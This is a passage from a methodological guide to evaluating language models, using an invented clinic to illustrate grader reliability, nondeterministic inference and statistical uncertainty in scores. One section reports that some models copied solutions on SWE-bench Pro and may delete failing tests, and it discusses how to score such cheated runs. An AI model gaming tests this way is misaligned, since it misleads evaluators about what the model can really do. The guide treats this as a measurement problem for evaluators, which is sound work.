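In every run of this benchmark, a language model writes a new list of key points for each task and then judges the agent's work against it. The list can be stricter in one run than in another, the verdict can vary even with the same list, and the agent does the task differently each time. The 23 runs don't separate these three sources of variation. To measure how much comes from the grader, one would have to store the agent's work from one run and grade it many times, with the same list and with new lists.

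Providers also withdraw models that benchmarks use as graders. In *CARE-MH*, Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026) tried to reproduce the results of MentalChat16K, a benchmark for mental-health support, after its original graders had been withdrawn. They had newer models from the same two families grade the same answers, replacing GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4.1 and Gemini Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both newer models gave lower scores on nearly every measure, with the largest drops for qualities such as empathy and active listening, and smaller ones for safety. The experiment does not show which graders are closer to a clinician's judgement. Rankings were steadier than scores. The order of the models stayed largely the same when Sprigler and colleagues graded the same answers by the methods of three different benchmarks.

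It therefore seems reasonable to compare models that the same grader scored in the same period, but risky to compare this year's score with last year's if the grader has changed. An evaluator who has to replace a grader can have both graders score the same stored answers while both are available, and report the difference.

### Checking a grader against people

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check a language-model grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose the invented clinic also wants its model to draft replies, with a second language model as grader. Two nurses read 200 drafts, settle on a verdict for each, and compare their verdicts with the grader's:

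| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses accept | 170 | 10 | 180 |
| Nurses reject | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| All drafts | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The grader agrees with the nurses on 180 drafts, or 90%. That sounds good, but a grader that passed every draft would also agree on 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

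The nurses and the grader each pass 90% of the drafts, so by chance they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44 for this grader and 0 for the grader that passes everything.

The grader and the nurses each pass 180 drafts, so the grader's average is exactly right here, but its errors can still distort a comparison between models. Suppose the nurses would accept only 80% of another model's drafts. If the grader again passes 94.4% of the good drafts and half of the bad ones, it passes 0.8 × 94.4% + 0.2 × 50% = 85.6%, and a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 4.4. The distortion could be worse if the grader makes different errors on different models, and language models are known to favour their own writing.

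How high kappa should be depends on how much people agree with one another. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) compared ten grader set-ups with people's choices between two answers from different models and got kappas from 0.08 to 0.17. These are low, but members of the team reached only 0.2 when they judged 200 such cases themselves. Tastes differ, and many of the answers are about equally good. The clinic's staff should therefore also have the two nurses judge the drafts separately at first, to see how often they agree.

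The order of two answers can also affect which one a grader chooses. Lushtaku and colleagues have the grader judge each pair in both orders. The network suggests using several graders or several sets of criteria and measuring how well they agree. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, which uses the human verdicts on the sample to correct the grader's average for the whole test.

### When a program should do the grading

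When software can check whether a task succeeded, for example by looking for a file or a calendar appointment, a program is usually the better grader. Its verdict is the same every time, and a fluent claim of success doesn't change it. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark built by Vaghasiya and colleagues, programs check the facts first. A language model then judges only things like how clear a message is, and it cannot overrule a failed check. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%), and in the other 19 the benchmark was too strict. The result is promising, but the designers tested the method on their own benchmark, and the results they compare it with came from different tasks and mostly different models.

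Grading programs can also be wrong, and they repeat the same errors in every run. Vaghasiya and colleagues audited four existing benchmarks, with three experts reviewing 496 tasks, and found that the official verdict was wrong on 92 of them (18.5%). LiveMCPBench, which uses a language model as its grader, had the highest error rate, with 29 errors in 95 tasks. But BFCL, which grades with programs, had 40 errors in 200 tasks.

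In one task from another of the four benchmarks, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grading program fails it because it looks for the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In another task, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the customer to a human without returning either one. The agent passes because the program checks only that the database is unchanged. Grading programs therefore need to be checked against human verdicts as much as language models used as graders do.

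### Scoring a run in which the model cheats

Some models copied solutions in SWE-bench Pro, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models may also delete a test that they fail. Evaluators must decide how to score such runs. For example, a model might solve 60 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 20 and fail the other 20. Its score would be 60% if cheated runs count as failures, 75% (60 of 80) if the evaluator excludes them, and 80% if they count as successes.

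Counting a cheated run as a failure suits someone who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver. It may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved the task properly without the shortcut. Leaving out cheated runs raises the score if the model cheats mostly on the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks are easier. Counting cheating as success measures only what the grader will accept. Readers can reasonably want different measures, so it is best to publish the result under each rule, along with how often the model cheated.

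### The same set-up for every model, or the best one for each

An evaluator can compare models by giving them all the same prompt and scaffold. Differences in score then come from the models, at least under that set-up. But a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another, and the test then underrates the second model. The evaluator can instead look for the best set-up for each model, which gives a better idea of what each can do. The comparison then also depends on how much effort went into each set-up, and developers usually put the most effort into their own models.

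The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that grading should always be the same for all models, but that how far to standardise the prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test. Zhang and colleagues also accept a single fixed scaffold, but they would like to see tests that run at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. Such tests show whether the ranking of the models depends on the scaffold, at about four times the cost of a single run. Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench scores for each combination of model and scaffold, which at least avoids crediting the model with gains that come from the scaffold.

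The network's approach draws on AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards institute, NIST, on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The network's later guidance still refers readers to that draft, and no final version seems to have followed. The network takes three principles for designing a procedure from the draft: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. The network's own guidance mostly excludes tests of agents, so it offers less on scaffolds than on prompts and graders.

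Anyone who tunes a set-up needs to keep the data for tuning separate from the data for the final test. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using a handful of items for first experiments, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. It calls failure to keep these sets apart one of the most common and consequential mistakes. In the invented clinic, a final test on a quarter of the 1,000 messages would include only about 25 urgent ones, so the staff would do better to keep all 1,000 for the final test and tune on other messages.

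The clinic will use a whole system, so when the staff choose a model, it seems right to test each one with its best set-up. Suppose the first model scores 89% with the prompt that the staff wrote for it, and a second model scores 86% with that prompt but 91% with its own. A test with identical prompts would favour the first model, although the second would serve the patients better. After release, the staff want to know whether this month's system does as well as last month's, so they should hold every setting fixed.

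### A record of the settings

Published descriptions often leave out details another team would need to reproduce an evaluation. Berriche and colleagues looked at nine settings in each of eight benchmarks and could not reproduce 44 of the 72 from the documentation alone. The network recommends keeping the full logs of the model and the grader, along with the model version, provider, exact code version and all settings. For agents, Zhang and colleagues propose a "harness card" that also lists details such as the retry rules, the memory, and the points at which a human must approve an action.

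The record is more useful if it also tells people what to do after a change. Terminal-Bench builds this into its version numbers. A change in the first number means that users must run the test again, a change in the second that they can regrade stored answers, and a change in the third that the old results still hold. The last column of the invented clinic's record follows the same idea:

| Setting | Entry in the invented clinic's record | After a change |
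|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Predict how well the system will sort next month's messages | Review the whole procedure |
| Test data | 1,000 past messages, version 1.0, in random order | Rerun |
| Labels | One nurse's marks: 100 urgent, 900 routine | Regrade |
| Model | Model A, version 2.1, from its developer's own service; run on 3 March | Rerun |
| Prompt | Full text in the file "prompt 1.0"; two worked examples with a line break between them | Rerun |
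| Writing limits | Temperature 0; at most 200 tokens; no stop sequence | Rerun |
| Scaffold | Looks up the patient's record as it stood when the message arrived; no other tools | Rerun |
| Retries and time | One retry after a service error, none after an unreadable answer; 30 seconds per message | Rerun |
| Memory limits | Not relevant, because the model runs no programs | None |
| Reading the answer | The last line must be "urgent" or "routine"; capitals and full stops do not matter | Regrade |
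| Unreadable answers | Count as wrong and stay in the total; there were none | Regrade |
| Grader | A program compares the answer with the nurse's label | Regrade |
| Final score | Right answers divided by 1,000, with missed urgent messages and flags alongside | Recalculate |
| Earlier attempts | Four prompts, on 300 other messages; the record includes all four scores | None |
| Stored files | Every prompt, raw answer and verdict; code version 1.0 | None |
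| Result | 89% right; 20 of 100 urgent messages missed; 17% of messages flagged | None |

Before relying on the record, staff can ask a colleague who was not involved to repeat the test from it. Each question the colleague has to ask points to a missing entry.

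## Deal with computation that does not repeat exactly

Suppose a colleague at the invented clinic repeats the test from the full record, with the same messages, prompt and model version. The temperature is 0, so the model should always choose the most likely next token, but the verdict changes on 12 of the 1,000 messages. Seven verdicts go from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, so accuracy falls from 89% to 88.8%. A likely cause is that the server added the same numbers in a different order.

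### Why the likeliest token can change

Computers do most of a language model's arithmetic in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. They round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by an AI company in 2025, has this example:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

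0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to 10²⁰ that rounding removes it. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model scores each possible next token by adding up long lists of products, and a graphics processor (GPU) spreads this work over many cores. Servers handle requests in batches. In a large batch, each core can compute whole sums from start to end, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then add the parts. In the example above, one core working from left to right gets 0, but two cores get 0.1 if the second takes the two large numbers. The number of other people using a service can therefore change the last digits of the scores.

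Such small differences matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model chose "have". Each later token depends on the text so far, so the two answers can then become very different.

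Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's top two tokens are nearly tied. Let g be the natural logarithm of the first token's probability divided by the second's. Changing the GPU shifts g slightly, and the choice flips if the shift favours the second token and is larger than g. For about 1% of 2.6 million tokens from three small models, g was below 0.1, meaning that the first token was at most about 1.1 times as likely as the second. For small x, the share of tokens with g below x is roughly proportional to x, so making the arithmetic ten times more precise makes flips about ten times rarer, but not impossible.

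If p is the chance of a flip at each token, the chance that an answer of L tokens diverges somewhere is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

With p = 0.001, this probability is 0.1% for a one-token answer, 18% for 200 tokens and almost 100% for 10,000. The outputs of models that write out long reasoning are therefore the hardest to repeat exactly.

### Parallel processing alone is not to blame

A language model can give different answers to the same request because the number of other requests reaching the server varies unpredictably. This affects servers that run on GPUs and on other kinds of chip. Yuan and colleagues' paper gives another common explanation, that the cores of a GPU finish in an unpredictable order, which makes the order of the additions unpredictable too. Thinking Machines Lab quotes the paper's explanation and objects that it is incomplete. When the lab multiplied the same two large tables of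 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was identical to the last bit every time. In the calculations that a language model needs to produce text, the software normally fixes the order in which it combines the cores' results, so a server that receives exactly the same set of requests should return the same answers.

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that when tokens are exactly tied, LMDeploy, a program for running language models, lets parallel threads race to choose between them.

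To test its explanation, Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0. The lab got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The lab then rewrote three operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition:

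- normalisation, which rescales the numbers between steps
- matrix multiplication
- attention, which combines information from earlier tokens

For matrix multiplication, the simplest method is to divide the work the same way for every batch size. For attention, the lab fixed the size of each piece rather than the number of pieces. For example, it always divides 1,000 entries into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. With these changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

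The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. Generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the new operations and 42 after an improvement to attention. The experiment that produced the two birthplaces used one prompt and did not measure accuracy. Both birthplaces are right, because Queens is in New York City. The experiment is strong evidence for the cause, but it does not show how much a benchmark score would change.

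### How far scores and answer lengths can spread

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmarks by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on five sets of mathematics and programming tasks. Each model ran in 12 set-ups, one for each combination of GPU type (Nvidia's L40S or A100), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). They repeated this with three number formats, BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16 uses 7 of its 16 bits for the digits after the leading digit, FP16 uses 10 of its 16, and FP32 uses 23 of its 32.

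The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups, in percentage points, on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The paper's abstract describes the first figure as "up to 9% variation", but that figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, a larger set, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points.

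Answer lengths varied too. For the first model in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length on each AIME problem averaged 9,190 tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 119 tokens, though the two reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

FP32 solves most of the problem but roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, LayerCast, stores the model's weights in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged. (The version of the paper in the NeurIPS 2025 conference has a different title, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.)

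LayerCast makes the rounding errors smaller but does not keep the order of addition the same. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of GPU and found that, in BF16, the text differed on at least one of them for between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, the figure was at most 0.51%. Their method, ReproFuse, uses the same order of addition on every GPU for most of the calculation. It removed the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and in the other the text still differed for one problem. Thinking Machines Lab's operations make results independent of the batch size but not of the type of GPU.

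Some differences that look like hardware noise come from the prompt. Llama 3.2's prompt template inserts the current date, so the prompt changes if a test runs past midnight. This alone produced differences of up to 37.6% between GPUs before Cooper and colleagues held the date constant.

### The program that runs the model

Inference software loads a trained model and runs it. Pape and colleagues compared five such programs with a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library, using five models and four benchmarks. They kept the GPU, prompts and number format the same, set the temperature to 0 and sent one request at a time. The largest gap was 16.6 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, with the reference and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer.

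Much of this gap came from hidden settings. By default, Ollama penalises tokens that the model has already used, which hinders step-by-step calculation. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points. Ollama also added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt, and removing only that token raised the score by 7.4 points. Differences in the arithmetic had smaller effects, with no consistent direction. The largest was 3.5 points (7 of 198 questions) on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

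Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026), in *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, also found large differences in default settings. In their tests of three small models, vLLM stopped after 16 tokens by default, the Hugging Face programs stopped after 20, and Ollama had no limit. With matched settings and no random choice of tokens, the variance between programs was about 39% of the variance with default settings. They treat this split as rough because the causes can interact. The effect depended heavily on the model. Gemma's average score barely changed between programs, while Llama's moved by about 5 points with two of them.

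These differences rarely reverse a clear lead. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the models ranked in the same order as with the reference in 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark. The exception was LMDeploy on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B trailed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by one question instead of leading by five, as it did with the reference. It therefore seems safe to ignore the choice of program when one model leads by 20 points, but not when it leads by 2.

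Many answers can also change while the total stays similar, as in the invented clinic, where 12 verdicts changed but the score fell by only 0.2 points. If the clinic moves its model to its own computer, the staff should repeat the test with the program they will use there.

### Random seeds in training

Results were already hard to reproduce before large language models. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so training twice on the same data with different seeds produces two different models. Masoudian and colleagues cite Dodge and colleagues (2020), who found that this variation can make rankings unstable from one paper to the next.

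Fixing the random seed helps make training repeatable but may not be enough. Some versions of a common training operation add numbers in whatever order the cores finish, so parallel processing can cause differences between training runs, as is usually assumed. A team that trains its own model should record the seed and keep the trained model. To make a claim about a training method, the team needs to train with several seeds, because one model's good result may be due to luck.

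### Exact or statistical repetition

Exact repetition means getting the same answers token for token. It is useful for debugging because programmers can attribute any change in the output to their change in the code. Auditors may also need it to replay a decision. It requires controlling the whole machine, including the GPU, the inference software, the number format, and either the batch size or the use of operations whose results do not depend on batch size.

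Tools for exact repetition are becoming easier to get. SGLang, a widely used inference program, has a deterministic mode that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's operations and also works when the model picks tokens at random, according to its documentation, *Deterministic Inference*. vLLM-Ascend's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar feature that is still in beta. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, proposes generating text at normal speed, checking it against a repeatable calculation and going back if the two differ. This slows only the requests that need exact repetition.

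Statistical repetition means that repeated runs give the same distribution of scores, even if individual answers differ. Users of a hosted service can normally get only this kind of repetition, because the provider controls the hardware, software and batches. It is enough for most questions about how well a model performs. The hypothetical clinic rents its model, so the staff should run the test several times and describe the spread of scores. Another team has then repeated the result if its scores have the same average and a similar spread.

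Exact repetition can also hide near-ties. If the model scores two verdicts on a message almost equally, a deterministic server will still return the same one every time. On a server that is not deterministic, the verdict on some of these messages will change between runs, and the clinic could pass those messages to a nurse.

Most entries in this table follow Pape and colleagues' recommendations. The number of GPUs, the batch size and the date in the prompt are additions based on the experiments above.

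| What to record | For exact repetition on one's own machine | For statistical repetition on a hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The model file and its number format | Provider, exact model name, and any revision number or system fingerprint (a code for the provider's current set-up) |
| Software | Inference program, version and all its settings, ideally in a stored copy of the whole software environment | Every setting sent with the request |
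| Hardware and load | Type and number of GPUs; batch size | Date and time of each run |
| Routing | None | If a service passes requests on to several providers, which provider and model answered each one |
| Prompt | The final text after the template, including any date | The text sent |
| Results | Every answer, token for token | Number of runs, and the answer and verdict for each message in each run |

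Pape and colleagues also examined 9,018 conference papers whose authors had run open models themselves. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the inference software.

### When a provider retires a model version

Once a provider withdraws a hosted version, nobody outside the company can run it again. Other people can still check part of the result by regrading stored answers or recalculating the score, but they cannot test the old model on a new message or with a new prompt. A team that needs to be able to rerun a test years later should use a model whose file it can keep, and should also keep the software and access to suitable hardware.

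The successor is a different model, even if its name is almost the same. Suppose the invented clinic's provider announces that version 2.1 will close in three months. While both versions are available, the staff should run each of them several times on the same 1,000 messages and compare the verdicts message by message. The results for the new version then become the baseline for monitoring, because the old 89% accuracy and 17% flag rate belong to a model that the clinic no longer uses. (A hosted model can also change without any announcement, so the staff need a separate check for that.)

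The clinic also needs to store each prompt the model receives and each answer it gives in daily use. If a patient later asks why the system marked an urgent message as routine, the staff may be unable to reproduce the decision, because that version of the model is no longer available or because two options were nearly tied and the model now picks the other one. They could still look up the original prompt and answer.

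## Choose the number of questions and runs, and report the uncertainty

When a colleague at the invented clinic repeated the test, the model's accuracy fell from 89% to 88.8%, so the model is fairly steady on these 1,000 messages. The staff still don't know how it would have scored on a different 1,000 messages, some of them harder.

### Two questions about one score

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two things an evaluator may want to know. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on a benchmark's fixed set of items. Generalised accuracy is how well the model would do on all the items that could have been in the benchmark.

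Benchmark accuracy is enough if only the benchmark's own items matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving theory test with a published list of questions. The clinic needs generalised accuracy because next month's patients will write new messages.

The formulas in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) split the uncertainty of an average score into two parts:

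variance of the average = B / n + W / (nK)

Here n is the number of items and K is the number of runs per item. B is the variance between items in the model's chance of answering correctly. W is the variance between runs of the same item, averaged over the items. More items shrink both terms, while more runs shrink only the W term. The square root of the total is the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, the B term drops out because the items are fixed.

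If each answer is either right or wrong and the harness runs each item once, B + W is p(1 − p), where p is the score. For the clinic, that is 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.0979, so the standard error is √(0.0979 / 1,000), or 0.99 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from about 87.1% to 90.9%. If many similar clinics each collected 1,000 messages and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy.

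The colleague's repeat gives a rough estimate of W. With two runs, W is half the share of verdicts that changed. Twelve of 1,000 changed, so W is about 0.006, which leaves about 0.092 for B. The staff can now compare plans:

| Plan | Answers to grade | Standard error, these messages only | Standard error, all such messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, one run | 1,000 | 0.24 points | 0.99 points |
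| 1,000 messages, ten runs | 10,000 | 0.08 points | 0.96 points |
| 2,000 messages, one run | 2,000 | 0.17 points | 0.70 points |
| 10,000 messages, one run | 10,000 | 0.08 points | 0.31 points |

Ten runs on the same messages pin down benchmark accuracy very well but barely improve the estimate of generalised accuracy. Even unlimited runs would leave a standard error of 0.96 points, because the staff would still have only 1,000 messages. (New messages do cost more than reruns, since a nurse has to label them.)

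Wang illustrates this with two models that never change their answers. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, and the other gets 52. Rerunning the test would always give the same scores, but with different questions each model's score could easily change by 5, so a lead of 2 is weak evidence that the second model is better. Wang criticises the developers of Terminal-Bench, the command-line benchmark, for basing their confidence intervals only on the variation between runs.

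Reruns help more when a model's answers vary a lot from run to run. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, which makes W twice as large as B. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In one of Miller's examples, at temperature 0 the model always correctly answers a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always fails one it used to get right 40% of the time. The variance within questions (W) disappears, but the variance between questions (B) triples, and the total stays the same. The clinic tests at temperature 0 because it will use the model at that temperature, not to reduce the variance.

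### Compare two models message by message

Suppose a rival model scores 91% on the same 1,000 messages, with a standard error of 0.90 points. If the staff treat the two scores as coming from separate samples, the standard error of the difference is √(0.99² + 0.90²) = 1.34 points. The rival's lead of 2 points is then about 1.5 standard errors (z ≈ 1.5). Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 14% of the time, so the staff could not be confident that the rival is better.

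They can also compare the verdicts message by message:

| | Rival right | Rival wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model right | 870 | 20 | 890 |
| First model wrong | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| All messages | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

Each message now counts as +1 if only the rival is right, −1 if only the first model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 2 points, but its standard error is √((0.06 − 0.02²) / 1,000) = 0.77 points. That makes z about 2.6, so equally good models would differ by at least this much only about 1% of the time. The 95% interval for the rival's lead is 0.5 to 3.5 points.

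The conclusion changes because the first calculation allows for the possibility that the rival happened to receive easier messages. That cannot have happened, since both models received the same ones. In symbols, the variance of the difference for one message is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B) = 0.0979 + 0.0819 − 2 × 0.0601 = 0.0596

The covariance is large because the two models mostly fail on the same messages (the correlation between their scores is 0.67). If their failures were unrelated, the covariance would be near zero and pairing would barely reduce the uncertainty.

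The staff should repeat the comparison for the 100 urgent messages, which matter most. Suppose the rival catches 7 that the first model misses, and the first model catches 3 that the rival misses. The rival then leads by 84 to 80, but z is only about 1.3.

Pairing also makes reruns more useful. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, once the results are paired, scores usually vary more between runs than between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator treats their results as separate samples. Either pairing or averaging over many runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests scored right or wrong, so other kinds of score may behave differently.

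Readers who have only the published totals cannot pair the results. Wang suggests they assume, as a rule of thumb, that the paired standard error is about as large as the standard error of one model's score. For the clinic this gives 0.99 points instead of 0.77, a cautious overestimate. It is better for evaluators to publish the verdict on every item.

### How many items a comparison needs

An evaluator can estimate in advance how many items it takes to detect a difference δ:

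n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

V is the variance of the difference for one item. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. Miller's full version splits V into variance between items and variance between runs, so evaluators can also calculate how much adding runs would help.

With V = 0.0596 and δ = 0.02, the clinic needs about 1,170 messages. It would need about 3,500 if the staff treated the scores as separate samples. Detecting a lead of 1 point would take about 4,700 messages even with pairing, because halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of messages needed. The staff must guess V before the test, for instance from a small trial or from earlier models. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of 3 points takes 969 items, and he suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000.

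The clinic's sample gives a much less precise estimate for urgent messages. The model caught 80 of 100, and the interval around that 80% extends about 8 points each way. Halving that margin would take almost 400 urgent messages, or nearly 4,000 messages in all. The staff could search their archive for extra urgent messages, but they would then have to weight urgent messages at 10% and the rest at 90% when calculating overall accuracy.

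### Items that come in groups

These formulas treat each item as an independent draw, but some benchmarks contain groups of related items. MGSM, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, has 2,500 items made from 250 questions, each asked in several languages. A question that is hard for a model in French is probably hard for it in German too. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for these groups. The adjustment raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It tripled the standard error on DROP, which has several questions about each passage of text, but added only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

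For equal groups, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items per group and ρ is the correlation between items in a group. If the clinic's 1,000 messages came from 250 patients with four messages each, and ρ were 0.3, the factor would be 1.9. The test would be as precise as a test of about 526 independent messages, and the interval for accuracy would widen to 86.3–91.7%.

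*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which makes many versions of a mathematics problem from one template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 100 problems from ten templates. Intervals that ignored the templates were about equally wide in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score 51% of the time instead of 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks from the same software project are much less alike than problems from the same template. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

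Adjusting the interval afterwards works only if there are enough groups. Qiu resampled whole templates, and with ten of them the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. When all 40 SWE-bench tasks came from one project, the same approach failed every time, because a single project contains no information about how projects differ. Qiu's alternative, estimating ρ from a pilot or from other systems' earlier results, restored coverage to 93–98% for ordinary accuracy but fell short for pass@16 (success in any of 16 attempts).

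### Small benchmarks

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. Many specialised benchmarks have too few items for the theorem to apply. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 items and a known true accuracy. Even with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the truth only 92.5% of the time. Resampling the items at random (the bootstrap) did badly too. Bowyer and his co-authors recommend Wilson's interval for a single score:

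(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

This interval contains the true accuracies that would make the observed score unsurprising. For a score of 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely performs about as well. Bowyer and colleagues prefer it for small tests with grouped questions or paired comparisons between models.

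For the clinic's overall accuracy, Wilson's interval is 86.9% to 90.8%, so the choice of method hardly matters. For the share of urgent messages caught, the interval is 71% to 87%. At 1,000 urgent messages a week, the model could therefore be missing about 130 to 290 of them, a range that the single figure of 200 doesn't show. Bowyer and colleagues decline to give a number of items above which the simple formula is safe, because that depends on the test. Wilson's interval is no harder to use, so it seems sensible to use it for every simple percentage.

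### What NIST's statistical models add

Keller and colleagues wrote the report NIST AI 800-3 for the US standards institute in February 2026. They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). Besides simple averages, they used generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation.

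A basic model of this kind assumes that the chance p of a right answer depends on the ability of the language model and the difficulty of the item:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The software estimates the language models' abilities and the items' difficulties together from the answers. It treats the items as a sample from a larger population with a certain spread of difficulty, then calculates how each model would do on that population.

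According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, the mixed models gave accuracy figures for GPQA-Diamond similar to those from simple averages, but narrower intervals for generalised accuracy. Averaging several runs per item gave intervals of intermediate width. The usual standard error is valid for generalised accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy, so some pairs of models may differ reliably on the benchmark's items but not on the wider population of items.

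The method also shows where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Results differed more between questions on "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and more between attempts at the same question on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the first task and from reruns on the second.

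The extra precision depends on extra assumptions. For example, fitting a mixed model usually means assuming that question difficulties follow a bell curve, which may fit badly if a benchmark contains impossible items with wrong answer keys. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. For the clinic, with two models and 1,000 messages, a paired comparison is probably enough.

### Reporting the best of many results

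The best of several scores is too high on average, because luck usually contributes to it. That luck will not carry over to a new study with new items, so the finding may fail to replicate even if all the calculations were correct.

The clinic's staff tried four prompts on 300 other messages, where each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all four prompts were equally good and their errors independent, the winner's score would be about 1.9 points too high on average. The errors are correlated, though, because the staff tried the prompts on the same messages. With a correlation of 0.67, as between the two models, the winner's score would be about 1.1 points too high. The 89% doesn't have this bias because it comes from 1,000 messages that weren't used to choose the prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that reporting a tuned winner's score on the tuning data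 can turn near ties, or even slight losses, into apparent gains.

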